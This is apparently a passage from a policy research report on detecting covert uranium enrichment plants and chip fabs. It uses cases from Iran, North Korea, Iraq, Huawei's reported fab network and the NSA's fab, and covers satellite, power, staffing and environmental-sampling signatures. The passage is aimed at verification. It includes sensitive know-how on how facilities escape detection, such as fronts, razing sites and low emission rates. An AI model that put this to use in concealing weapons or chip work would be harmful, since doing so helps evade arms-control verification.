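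The agency had also seen regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. It estimates that the 60 percent stock had grown to 440.9 kg when the strikes began, and it no longer knows where that uranium is. It also cannot count Iran's centrifuges, because since February 2021 it has had no access to the workshops that make and assemble them. A plant that enriched this uranium further could fit in a single room.

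In April 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security noted a new security perimeter around another site, a large tunnel complex south of Natanz, according to All Israel News' *US considers civilian nuclear program without enrichment as Iran fortifies nuclear sites*. The institute expects the complex to hold a workshop for assembling centrifuges, replacing one that an explosion destroyed in 2020. Iran had announced that it would build such a workshop in the mountains near Natanz, but satellite pictures cannot rule out that Iran will also enrich uranium there.

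### North Korea's new halls

The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009, but it has become better at recognising enrichment buildings there. Workers began a new building at Yongbyon in December 2024 and finished the outside in May 2025, according to Korea Daily's *North Korea may be expanding uranium enrichment, international atomic watchdog warns*. That summer, the agency suspected it was for enrichment. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* reports that the building was similar in size and design to the two known enrichment plants.

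Kim Jong Un visited a centrifuge hall in June 2026, and state media published photographs without giving its location. The IAEA compared them with satellite images taken during construction of the Yongbyon building and concluded that the hall was in that building. AsiaOne's *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) adds that the building has centrifuges on both floors, with room for up to 28 cascades. An estimate of the floor space based on the roof alone would have missed half of it. The same report mentions signs that the Kangson annex started operating in January 2026, about a year and a half after its exterior was complete.

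The photographs still did not show how much the plant makes. The IAEA could not confirm how many machines were in each cascade, how well they performed or how much of the time they ran, according to Financial News (2026). Analysts at VERTIC, a verification group in London, estimated North Korea's total capacity at 90,900 SWU a year. That would produce about 375 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, or 13 significant quantities, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026).

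Construction at a site that people already watch is now hard to miss. Grossi told the board in November that North Korea had begun another extension of its original Yongbyon hall in mid-September 2026 and finished the outside by late October. Analysts at the news service NK Pro had reported the work before the end of September (Zwirko, 2026, *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*). They took at most two weeks to find it, whereas the public took about 16 years to learn about Kangson.

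There may be sites that nobody watches in this way. South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, said in 2025 that North Korea was running four enrichment facilities, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). The IAEA has publicly identified three enrichment buildings, at Yongbyon and Kangson. The minister may have counted an annex separately or included a plant whose location is not public.

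### The plants nobody has found

These four cases can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because the list contains only plants that came to light. If states had built eight plants and hidden four successfully, the public record would look the same, but the true detection rate would be 50 percent.

The periods of secrecy have a similar bias. They can only be measured for plants that are no longer secret, which leaves out any plant that is still hidden and may already have stayed hidden longer than Kangson did. An average of the four cases would therefore probably understate how long searchers take to find a plant.

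Intelligence services know about some plants that the public does not, but they rarely say how many. In 2009, American officials declined to tell a reporter how many secret nuclear sites Iran had. Gerami and Acton (2009), in *What Else Is Iran Hiding?*, warned that Fordow might not be the only one, because a centrifuge plant needs a supply of uranium feed. The IAEA later concluded that Iran had run an undeclared pilot plant for processing uranium at Varamin, near Tehran, from 1999 to 2003. Iran had demolished most of it by the end of 2004, years before inspectors learned what it was. The plant did not enrich uranium, but it shows that a state can run and demolish a nuclear site before inspectors identify it.

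Formal models do not solve this problem. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model the contest between hiding and detection with an index for each, starting detection at 50 and concealment at 20. They chose these values to reflect a consensus among researchers that detection has the advantage, but that consensus rests largely on the same known cases. They present the model as an aid to thinking, not a forecast. They also note that safeguards largely missed Iraq's nuclear programme, which included electromagnetic enrichment, until 1991.

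The closest thing to a full count comes from South Africa, which gave up its weapons and invited inspectors to check everything. The inspectors received the enrichment plant's production records, interviewed former staff and recalculated the plant's daily output. According to the National Academies study, they could account for the highly enriched uranium to within 25 kg, roughly one significant quantity. They had the government's cooperation and knew where the plant was, but anyone looking for an undeclared plant usually has neither advantage.

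## Looking for the building: chip fabs whose purpose or owner was obscured

A satellite analyst can see much more at a fab than at a centrifuge hall, because a fab is larger, uses far more power and water, and needs more equipment outside the building. In the best-documented disputes about secret fabs, the buildings stood in plain view in industrial districts, but outsiders were unsure who ran them and which chips they would make.

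### What a fab looks like from above

The U.S. Army's *Identification Features of Industries in General*, from a training course for imagery analysts, lists signs common to most industry, including substations, water sources and tanks or ponds for treating waste. According to the course, analysts recognise fabrication plants mainly by their buildings, because these plants have few bulk materials, little outdoor equipment and little visible waste. A chip fab fits both descriptions, and this combination is a better sign than any single feature. Its products leave in ordinary lorries, but the building stands among tanks, pipes and treatment works like those of a small chemical plant.

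A fab's main building is a wide, tall block with few windows. The tools stand on one floor, with fans and filters above and pumps and pipes below, so even a fab with a single working floor is several storeys high. The building has a heavy frame with thick columns to limit vibration, but an analyst can see these only before the walls and roof go on.

The whole building is also much bigger than the cleanroom. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Microelectronics Laboratory* describes a research fab with about 1,700 square metres of cleanroom in a building of 6,500 square metres. At that ratio, the 6,000 to 10,000 square metres of cleanroom estimated earlier for a minimum fab would need a building with 23,000 to 39,000 square metres of total floor space. The ratio may be too high for a production plant, because research buildings contain more offices and laboratories.

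An analyst would look outside the building for cooling towers, scrubbers that wash acids and other chemicals out of the exhaust, and a gas yard, often with the tall column of a plant that extracts nitrogen from air. Air ducts can also be conspicuous. Star Tribune's *Why computer-chip factories from the 1980s are still going strong in Bloomington* mentions giant ducts jutting out of the ground at a working chip plant in Minnesota. Tools arrive over several months, once the shell is complete. A satellite could miss any one delivery, but it would have many chances to photograph crates and cranes while workers installed 200 tools.

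Most of these features also fit other factories. A display factory is the closest match, because it prints circuits on glass in a large cleanroom and uses many of the same gases. Solar-cell factories also use these gases and produce acid waste, but they need less air filtration. Battery factories have large halls with dried air and high-capacity power supplies, but they don't need nearly as much purified water.

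| Feature | Other plants that have it | If the fab were small | If the fab were underground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall block on a heavy frame | Display factories | The size of an ordinary factory | Not visible, but tunnelling leaves rock and new roads |
| Gas plant and storage tanks | Display and solar factories | Tanks and regular tanker deliveries | Tanks or deliveries near an entrance |
| Substation and generators | Most large factories and data centres | Similar to those of a medium-sized factory | A power supply still has to reach the site |
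| Water treatment | Display, solar and chemical plants | Smaller, with the same functions | Water intake and discharge |
| Exhaust and cooling equipment | Display and solar factories, and data centres for cooling | Smaller, but still needed | Vents and some way to release heat |
| Tool deliveries | Display and solar factories | Still about 200 tools | Crates and cranes at an entrance |

A mature-node fab of no concern to analysts, such as one making 28-nanometre chips for cars, would also match every row, so analysts cannot tell it from a leading-edge fab in a satellite picture.

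Other buildings can be mistaken for either kind of plant. A study of satellite imagery from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, includes a suspected centrifuge plant in Syria that turned out to be a cotton textile plant. According to the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *NSA Texas Cryptology Data Center, Texas*, a former Sony chip plant in San Antonio became a data centre for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, in 2010.

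### The 2023 warning about Huawei

In August 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, warned that Huawei was building a secret network of fabs across China. The SIA said Huawei had bought at least two existing plants, was building three more and was receiving about $30 billion from the state. Bloomberg first reported the allegations, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Huawei is Building Secret Network for Chips, Trade Group Reportedly Warns* summarizes them.

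The alleged secret was Huawei's role. The United States had restricted sales to Huawei since 2019, so a fab under another company's name might be able to buy American tools that Huawei could not. Neither Huawei nor the SIA immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* named five companies in the network. Pensun would make 28- and 40-nanometre logic chips, and SiEn, in Qingdao, made microcontrollers at 28 to 180 nanometres. Fujian Jinhua and SwaySure were memory companies, and PXW specialised in image sensors and radio chips. Tom's Hardware concluded that these fabs would not be able to make advanced processors.

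Much of the public evidence linking these companies to Huawei came from company records and executives' past jobs. PXW's head was a former Huawei executive, according to eeNews Europe's *Huawei reportedly building secret fab network*. EqualOcean, citing Chinese state media, reported that SwaySure began in March 2022 with 5 billion yuan of registered capital and that the city of Shenzhen owned the whole company. These facts are consistent with a front for Huawei, but also with a city investing in its chip industry and hiring people from its largest technology company.

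Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) used satellite pictures in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* to show that Pengjin, a start-up not subject to American restrictions, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, which was. The pictures also showed a new Pensun fab next to a SMIC fab. At another site, a bridge with an automated track joined two SMIC fabs, only one of which was on the US Entity List.

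The pictures show that the buildings are close together and, at the SMIC site, that wafers could move between them. Patel and colleagues infer that the neighbours share tools, but they give no record of a particular tool or wafer moving between them. The bridge is much stronger evidence than proximity alone, because a company would be unlikely to pay for an automated wafer track it did not intend to use.

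They also estimated that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. That would have made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. If the estimate is roughly right, foreign toolmakers knew about the fabs and had probably sent engineers to many of them, but the toolmakers could still have been wrong about who owned the fabs.

### Guanlan, 2025

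In May 2025 the Financial Times published a study of three large plants in Guanlan, a suburban area of Shenzhen. The study compared satellite pictures from 2022 and April 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production*. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* says the newspaper also relied on site visits and people close to the manufacturers.

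The pictures showed how large the complex was and when it was built, while people supplied the account of who ran it. Huawei was said to run one of the three plants, to make 7-nanometre phone processors and its Ascend AI processors. The other two belonged to SwaySure and to SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking tools.

Later summaries differ on how far the work had got. heise online describes Huawei's plant as already operating, while The Asia Business Daily describes all three plants as under construction. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei costruisce fabbriche segrete di chip per combattere le sanzioni statunitensi* reports that the SiCarrier and SwaySure plants were finished in 2024. A picture of a completed roof can't settle this, because installing and adjusting a fab's tools may take many more months.

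Huawei denied links to both start-ups, but industry experts said that it supported them with money, staff and technology, according to TecnoAndroid. The US Commerce Department also links SiCarrier to Huawei, listing "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" among the company's aliases, according to Sinocities' *China's Chip Cities*. The alias is specific enough to suggest that American officials had a document or an informant, but they are trying to restrict Huawei and have not published their evidence.

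Construction at Guanlan had been visible for about a year when the SIA gave its warning. At the time, Tom's Hardware expected Huawei's network to make only ordinary chips. Less than two years later, the Financial Times's sources described a plant for AI processors. Commercial satellite images could have shown the buildings going up in the meantime, but not which account was right.

### Reports of new plants in 2026

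The Financial Times returned to the subject in August 2025. The Standard's *China aims to triple AI chip output reducing Nvidias dependency FT says* reports that a plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips was due to start production by the end of that year, with two more to follow in 2026. Together the plants could make more than SMIC's similar lines. The newspaper could not establish who owned them, and Huawei said it had no plans to have its own plants.

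SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes fabs built for Huawei and staffed by its employees, and says SemiAnalysis believes Huawei owns them. The staffing matters because a company whose employees run a plant controls it in practice, whoever holds the shares. SemiAnalysis relies on other reporting for the comparison with SMIC's output, so its agreement with the Financial Times on that point is not independent confirmation.

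Huawei's denials are also hard to reconcile with a later Financial Times report. According to The Next Web's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*, Huawei was testing a Chinese-made DUV scanner on its own production lines. These might be research lines, which a company could have without owning a commercial fab.

The reported number of fabs in the alleged network has grown from the SIA's five to 11. In May 2025, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, attributed the higher number to two South Korean outlets, which counted fabs that Huawei controlled "directly or indirectly". Part of the increase may therefore come from a broader definition of control. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (Amir, July 2026) also described a network of 11 fabs behind state-owned fronts, which Huawei denies. Amir considers the US Entity List designations the nearest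 thing to official confirmation that the companies work as one.

That month, Li (2026) reported in *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* that Huawei, SwaySure and the government were planning a new DRAM fab in Shenzhen. DRAM is the type of memory used to make HBM. The planned capacity was 140,000 wafers a month, according to *China's Memory Manufacturing Push*. About 1 percent of that would be enough for 100,000 H100-class processors a year, if the plant could make good enough HBM.

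Slashdot's *Is Huawei Building Its Own DRAM Fab?* quotes an article warning that nobody had independently confirmed the plan and that many technical details came from a single account on the social network X. If the builders go ahead at that scale, satellite images will show the building long before outsiders can confirm Huawei's share in it.

### The NSA's fab at Fort Meade

The United States has also run a fab for secret chips without hiding the building. The NSA set up its Special Processing Laboratory in 1990, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy* (2025), and the chipmaker National Semiconductor operated it. In a museum guide, the NSA says the lab opened in 1991 because commercial suppliers could not easily meet the agency's needs and because some of the chips were highly classified.

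The fab stood at the agency's headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland. *NSA seeking new business for in-house CMOS wafer fab*, a trade magazine article by Rhea from the late 1990s, describes a cleanroom of about 1,900 square metres and a smaller packaging centre. The fab had cost more than $200 million and started about 1,000 six-inch wafers a month, using processes of 500 to 1,000 nanometres. By area, that equals 250 modern wafers a month, close to the 280 needed to make 100,000 H100-class processors a year, though the fab's chips and tools were far simpler.

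By then the NSA was openly looking for customers. It had exhibited at technical conferences since 1993, and its marketing director told an audience in Virginia Beach about the fab's output and yields. The director named several government customers but described others only as "the intelligence community". The agency kept secret what some of the chips did and who wanted them, but it didn't need to hide the building to do that. According to the trade publisher I-Connect007, the NSA closed the fab because keeping the technology up to date became too expensive.

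Nobody is publicly known to have discovered a leading-edge fab whose existence had been secret. This only weakly supports Koopmanschap and Barten's view that covert fabs are infeasible, because states have had little reason to hide a fab completely. No treaty bans leading-edge fabs, and a state that wants to evade export controls only has to hide the fab's owner or the type of chip it makes. States that built secret enrichment plants had much stronger reasons to conceal the buildings.

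### Power and heat

Researchers have tested satellite detection more carefully on data centres than on fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts. The figure comes from a single study of one image classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The largest one it missed drew 3.2 megawatts. The figure also applies only to data centres that nobody has tried to hide.

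This limit depends on what a data centre looks like, so it may not apply to the minimum fab, even though the fab would draw a similar amount of power (several to 20 megawatts). A 10-megawatt data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres, and the main clue is its cooling equipment, which is unusual for such a small building. According to the American survey that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

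A fab spreads its power over much more floor than a data centre. At 2 kilowatts per square metre of cleanroom and Lincoln Laboratory's ratio of cleanroom to building, it would use about half a kilowatt per square metre overall, a tenth of the data centre's figure. A 15-megawatt fab would also be well above 18,500 square metres, and buildings that large commonly have cooling towers. A classifier trained on data centres could therefore easily miss it. One trained on fabs might do better, because it could also use the gas yard and water treatment, but nobody appears to have published a test of one.

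Electricity records might help an inspector find a hidden fab. A fab runs day and night, so its demand hardly changes, while most commercial buildings use less at night. Data centres, cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and many factories have similarly flat demand, so the records would give the inspector a list of sites to check. The grid operator would probably refuse to provide the records if the state were hiding a fab.

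Nearly all the electricity a fab uses ends up as heat. Satellites might detect this heat, as they can a plutonium reactor's, but many ordinary factories release as much as a small fab. Thermal images would be more useful at a site already under suspicion. *Unlocking the operational reality of industrial assets* (2025), by the British company SatVu, advertises such images at a resolution of 3.5 metres, by day and night. A series of thermal images might have shown whether the Guanlan plants were running or still empty, though not what they made.

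The chips may be easier to find than the fab. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) used satellite pictures and public documents to estimate that one Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia could supply up to 286 megawatts to AI computers, more than 14 times the upper estimate of the minimum fab's power use. An analyst who finds more AI computers than the known supply of chips can explain has a reason to look for an unknown fab, even without a candidate building.

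### The people who work there

A fab with 1,000 staff needs car parks or buses, a canteen and perhaps dormitories. Shifts change at night and at weekends, so the car park never empties. Analysts can see this from above, but a large hospital or a battery factory looks much the same. Recruitment is more revealing because chipmaking requires specific skills. EqualOcean reported that SwaySure had hired Yukio Sakamoto, the former president of the Japanese memory maker Elpida, so outsiders could tell, before the company had a working fab, that it intended to make memory chips.

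Staff are also the most likely source for facts that pictures don't show. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases three of its six layers of verification on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. It gives satellite pictures only a supporting role. The paper is about the use of AI chips, but the Huawei cases support ranking people above pictures for fabs too, since the claims about who ran the Guanlan plants came from people.

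Baker and colleagues caution that whistleblower programmes depend on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A fab is harder to keep secret because it needs many employees, but most of them need not know that anything is wrong. A technician who looks after an etching machine may never learn who owns the company or which processor is on the wafer, and would have nothing to report unless the whole plant was obviously secret.

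## Sampling dust, air and water

Inspectors can learn what a plant does from the material that escapes from it. An enrichment plant releases uranium with an unnatural mix of isotopes, so a few specks of dust can show what happened in a building. A fab releases far more material, but other factories use the same gases, acids and metals.

### From a cotton cloth to a mass spectrometer

The IAEA's sampling kit contains two pairs of latex gloves, some resealable bags and six to ten cotton cloths, each 10 centimetres square, according to *Swipe check* (Dixit, 2016). An inspector wipes a cloth over a dusty surface, such as a ledge or the top of a machine, and seals it in a bag inside another bag. Inspectors take several swipes in each place so that different laboratories can check one another's results. The agency packs the kits in a clean room and keeps them under its inspectors' control, because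 one stray particle could lead to a false accusation.

Staff at the agency's laboratory near Vienna first screen the bags for radioactivity. They then replace the country's name with a code and send the samples to outside laboratories, which numbered 19 in 2016. They also slip in blank cloths and cloths with known amounts of uranium to test the laboratories, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002).

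The laboratories use two methods. In bulk analysis, chemists dissolve the whole cloth and measure the average composition of its uranium. In particle analysis, they measure single grains. If a cloth held 999 grains of natural uranium and one grain of the same size enriched to 90 percent, bulk analysis would show an average of 0.8 percent uranium-235, barely above the natural level. Particle analysis would reveal the enriched grain.

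Analysts often measure single grains with a secondary ion mass spectrometer, which fires a beam at the sample and knocks charged atoms off the surface. A magnetic field bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so the instrument can count uranium-235 and uranium-238 separately, and the ratio gives the enrichment. Within 24 hours, analysts at the European Commission's laboratory in Karlsruhe can locate the uranium among millions of dust particles and then measure all the uranium isotopes in selected grains, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Environmental sample analysis*.

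Laboratories can detect and analyse tiny amounts of uranium. A table in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a study for the US Congress, lists the detection limit for uranium as about 5 million atoms, and the amount needed to measure its isotopes as 5 billion. A grain one micrometre across, about a hundredth of the width of a hair, contains roughly 10 billion atoms.

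Such grains are also hard to get rid of. When uranium hexafluoride leaks, it reacts with moisture in the air to form uranyl fluoride, a solid that settles as dust. People, equipment and draughts carry the dust into corridors and neighbouring rooms. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that even thorough washing was unlikely to remove every particle. The uranium also decays too slowly for waiting to help, since the half-life of uranium-235 is about 700 million years.

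Isotope measurements can show more than the level of enrichment. Depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium, is the waste from enrichment. Uranium-234, a rare natural isotope, helps identify the method, because centrifuges enrich it along with uranium-235, while electromagnetic and laser methods can separate the two. Uranium-236 forms in reactors, so finding it shows that a plant has handled uranium recovered from used fuel. Ordinary chemical processes cannot produce these changes. In nature, the uranium-235 share is almost the same everywhere except in an ore deposit in Gabon, where a chain reaction occurred over a billion years ago.

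A swipe sample is much less informative about quantity and timing. One grain of uranium enriched to 90 percent could come from a plant that made a gram or a tonne, and it could have arrived last week or 20 years ago.

### Iraq's electromagnetic plants, 1991

The IAEA first relied on these methods in Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had removed much of the incriminating equipment before inspectors arrived and had invented explanations for the rest. The inspectors wiped surfaces and collected soil, plants and water. During their first eight inspections in 1991, they took 464 such samples and 389 samples of nuclear material.

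The analysts found uranium that did not match anything Iraq had declared. Some of it was so depleted that only an electromagnetic or laser process could have produced it. Commercial enrichment plants usually leave about 0.3 percent uranium-235 in their waste, but one later sample from a part of an Iraqi machine contained only 0.06 percent.

Nobody believed that Iraq was ahead of Western countries in laser enrichment. That left the calutron, a machine that uses large magnets to separate a beam of uranium ions by weight. The United States had enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb with calutrons and then replaced them because they were inefficient. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, experts took a while to accept that anyone would choose such an old method.

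Iraq admitted the programme after three inspections. It had operated calutrons at Tarmiya and Tuwaitha and was building another plant at Ash Sharqat. Besides the samples, the evidence included a defector's description of the programme and photographs inspectors took in June of trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military site near Fallujah.

Tuwaitha also had civilian reactors, which the IAEA had inspected for years without noticing the weapons work. IAEA staff later said that routine environmental sampling in the 1980s would easily have exposed it. They are probably right that samples would have contained traces of the enrichment work, but Iraq might have put the calutrons elsewhere if it had expected such sampling.

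The same campaign produced several false leads. An American scientist apparently carried particles from a laboratory in the United States to several Iraqi sites, where colleagues collected them. Caesium from the Chernobyl accident appeared in other samples. One building's concrete contained 25 parts per million of natural uranium, close to the level in some ores.

### Kalaye Electric, 2003

The Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran is the best-known test of whether refurbishing a site can remove the evidence. In February 2003, Iran told the IAEA that it had developed its centrifuges from published information and computer simulations, without using any uranium. The agency suspected that work had taken place at Kalaye and asked to take samples there. Iran let inspectors visit in March but still refused to allow swipe sampling in July.

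Iran finally allowed the sampling in August. The inspectors noticed "considerable modification of the premises" since March, which Iran said was to turn a store into a laboratory. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) warned that the changes might make the sampling less accurate. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, which came from one room of the workshop, according to Dawn's *Iran not cleared yet*.

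Iran later admitted to testing centrifuges at Kalaye with imported uranium hexafluoride in 1999 and 2002. Inspectors had already noticed that 1.9 kg of the gas was missing from two small cylinders, a loss Iran had blamed on leaking valves and summer heat. The cylinder measurements, the swipes and access to the workshop together undermined the claim that Iran had used no uranium.

Inspectors had also found highly enriched particles at Natanz. They reported this to Iran on 11 June 2003, two weeks before Iran fed any uranium into a centrifuge there, so the plant could not have made them. Iran said that it had never enriched beyond 1.2 percent with centrifuges and that the particles had arrived on second-hand parts from abroad. This explanation contradicted its earlier account of a home-grown programme.

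If Iran was right, the places the parts came from should have had the same kinds of particle. In early 2005, inspectors took samples in a country where Iran said the supply network had stored the parts. That May, Pakistan sent centrifuge components and uranium samples to the IAEA laboratory for comparison, according to Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Receives Pakistani Centrifuge Components, Uranium Samples* (2005).

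The analysts finished their work on the components in August. The IAEA concluded in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) that the results "tend, on balance, to support" a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched uranium. Nuclear Engineering International relayed a less cautious Washington Post account, which said scientists had definitively matched the highly enriched particles to the Pakistani equipment but had less clear results for the low-enriched ones. That November, the IAEA (2005) was still investigating the low-enriched particles and some of the highly enriched ones.

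The comparison was a fair test because it could have contradicted Iran's account. A match shows that imported parts can account for certain particles, but it does not rule out other, similar uranium. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Criticizes Iran Cooperation* listed undisclosed experiments and hidden nuclear material as alternatives that were still possible earlier in the investigation.

Moving contaminated equipment also spreads particles to places where nobody enriched anything. A diplomat complained to Dawn that inspectors therefore learned little from finding particles at more sites. At Lavisan-Shian, another site in Tehran, Iran razed the buildings before the IAEA could visit. Inspectors later took swipe samples from vacuum equipment that had been there and found particles enriched to 36 and 54 percent, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). Iran again blamed the supplier.

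### Finding an unknown plant from a distance

The inspectors at Kalaye already knew where to look. To find a plant whose location is unknown, inspectors must detect its emissions in the open air, where wind dilutes them and natural uranium dust is everywhere.

In 1999, an IAEA study group estimated that a centrifuge plant making 25 kg of highly enriched uranium a year would release between 0.01 and 1 gram of it in that time. The group then tested an imaginary network of 26 air-sampling stations in the Middle East. The network would probably detect a plant that extracted plutonium from reactor fuel, because such plants release krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is very hard to trap and remains detectable more than 100 kilometres downwind. It could detect a centrifuge plant in only a tiny fraction of the region, even at the highest release rate. The National Academies concluded that sampling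 for centrifuge plants was practical only over small areas, such as the Korean peninsula.

Measurements from centrifuge plants suggest that even those estimates may be generous. *Source Terms for Routine UF6 Emissions* (Kemp, 2010) uses the operator's records from three plants at Capenhurst in England. The median release for the whole site was 0.015 grams of uranium per 1,000 SWU. The individual plants ranged from 0.021 grams at the oldest to 0.00072 grams for cascade operations at the newest, a factor of almost 30. Kemp cautions against generalising from a single site.

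The plant described earlier, which makes one significant quantity a year from natural uranium, needs about 5,360 SWU. It would release 0.08 grams of uranium a year at the Capenhurst site's median rate, and between about 0.004 and 0.11 grams over the range of rates there. Not all of this would be highly enriched, because much of the release at a centrifuge plant comes from connecting and disconnecting cylinders, and most of the uranium in those cylinders is feed or waste.

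By a rough calculation, a plant releasing 0.08 grams of uranium evenly over a year would add about 2.5 femtograms (millionths of a billionth of a gram) to each cubic metre of air ten kilometres downwind in a steady moderate breeze. This is hard to detect because ordinary dust contributes about 80,000 femtograms of uranium to the same volume. A sampler would have to filter about 2,000 cubic metres of air to catch one particle a micrometre across, and the wind rarely blows steadily towards it. But 0.08 grams is enough for more than ten billion such particles, so wiping surfaces at the plant with a cotton cloth can still pick up plenty of them, even if air sampling in the next town would find practically nothing.

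Conversion plants, which make the uranium hexafluoride, leak far more. Kemp found median releases of 16 grams per tonne of uranium at an American plant with a poor record and 3.7 grams at a well-run Canadian one. A French plant that carried out only the last step released 0.11 grams per tonne. At these rates, converting the 6 tonnes of uranium that the enrichment plant needs each year would release about 100, 22 and 0.7 grams.

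An older estimate, in a 2008 article by Kemp, was higher still. It was based on data from an American plant of the 1960s that lost 0.24 grams per kilogram. At that rate, supplying the 12.5 tonnes a year the article assumed would have released 3 kg a year. Kemp's later measurements showed that the old plant was not typical of modern ones.

Conversion plants are not easy to find despite their larger releases, because the uranium they release normally has its natural isotope mix. A detector would have to identify the chemical compound instead. In MIT News' *Explained*, Kemp proposed spreading small solar-powered boxes around a country, each with a fan and a sensor for uranyl fluoride. After a detection, analysts would use weather records to trace the air back, ideally to a few buildings or city blocks. The sensors would have to be extremely sensitive and cheap, and none existed in 2018.

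Kemp (2016) reviewed the field in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* and found that nobody had deployed a robust detection system. Kemp attributed this to cost, the limits of detectors, simple countermeasures and uncertainty about signal strength. More research could help, but Kemp expected long-term verification to depend on other methods because countermeasures would remain possible.

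### What a fab releases

A fab releases material by the kilogram or tonne. In etching, a machine turns a gas such as carbon tetrafluoride (CF4) into a reactive plasma that removes exposed film from the wafer. Deposition machines coat their own walls as well as the wafers, so fabs clean the machines with nitrogen trifluoride (NF3). Nearly all the NF3 breaks down during modern cleaning, but CF4 is so stable that most of it can pass through the machine unchanged.

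The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2006 guidelines for greenhouse gas inventories give default releases, for a fab without treatment equipment, of 0.9 kg of CF4 and 0.04 kg of NF3 per square metre of silicon. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of 0.071 square metres, so the 3,300 wafers needed for 100,000 processors would release about 210 kg of CF4 and 9 kg of NF3 a year. The real figures could be several times higher or lower, because these factors are old, modern chips need more steps, and fabs now use more NF3.

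Many fabs treat their exhaust gas with burners or plasma units, which the IPCC assumes destroy about 90 percent of the CF4 and 95 percent of the NF3. That would leave roughly 20 kg of CF4 and half a kilogram of NF3.

A fab's waste water also contains clues. Fabs use hydrofluoric acid to clean wafers and remove oxide, and they treat the waste with calcium to turn most of the fluoride into a solid. American rules limit the monthly average fluoride concentration in a fab's discharge to 17.4 milligrams per litre. Fabs usually develop light-sensitive coatings with a 2.38 percent solution of tetramethylammonium hydroxide (TMAH). Few industries other than chip and display manufacturing use so much TMAH, but bacteria in a treatment plant can break it down.

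Large amounts of some metals remain in waste water after treatment. Hsu and colleagues (2011) studied a stream below a science park in Taiwan with many chip factories. They measured up to 400 micrograms of dissolved tungsten per litre in the treated waste water, compared with a world river average below 0.1. Chipmakers use tungsten to connect transistors to the wiring above. The sediment also contained far more tungsten than ordinary rock, so a riverbed sample could reveal discharges that had already stopped.

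Light-sensitive coatings and other fab chemicals contain PFAS, a large family of very persistent fluorine compounds. Jacob, Barzen-Hanson and Helbling (2021) found hundreds of nanograms per litre of well-known PFAS in waste water from American electronics fabs, along with many compounds that standard tests do not cover.

| Release | Published amount | Effect of treatment | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
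| CF4 | 0.9 kg per m² of silicon, untreated | Destroys about 90 percent | Aluminium smelters, display factories |
| NF3 | 0.04 kg per m² of silicon, untreated | Destroys about 95 percent | Display and solar factories, plants that make NF3 |
| Fluoride | US limit of 17.4 mg per litre, monthly average | Turns most of it into a solid | Aluminium, glass and fertiliser plants |
| TMAH | 2.38 percent in the fresh developer | Bacteria can break it down | Display factories |
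| Tungsten | Up to 400 µg per litre after treatment | Left high levels at the Taiwanese site | Mines, makers of cutting tools |
| PFAS | Hundreds of ng per litre for known compounds | Ordinary treatment removes little | Firefighting foam, metal plating, textiles |

The best clue would be high levels of tungsten, TMAH and fluoride together in a stream, which would be hard to explain without a chip factory nearby. Sampling streams would also be more practical than sampling air, because an analyst can trace a chemical upstream more easily than through shifting winds.

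### Hydrogen and tin from EUV scanners

The tin and hydrogen used in an EUV scanner might seem to offer a more specific sign. The scanner's light source fires a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, turning them into plasma that emits EUV light. Hydrogen flows through the machine to keep tin off the mirrors, partly by reacting with the tin to form a gas that pumps can remove.

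The droplets are about 27 micrometres across, so a source running all day uses around 300 grams of tin. Most of this stays in the machine's collectors or in the exhaust treatment system. Any tin that escaped would have the same isotopes as the tin in solder, food cans and soil, so mass spectrometry could not distinguish it from tin from those sources.

Hydrogen use is larger, at hundreds of litres a minute. But 500 litres a minute is only about 65 kg a day, while a large ammonia plant uses well over 100 tonnes. Fabs also need hydrogen for other steps, and they commonly burn the exhaust, which leaves water vapour.

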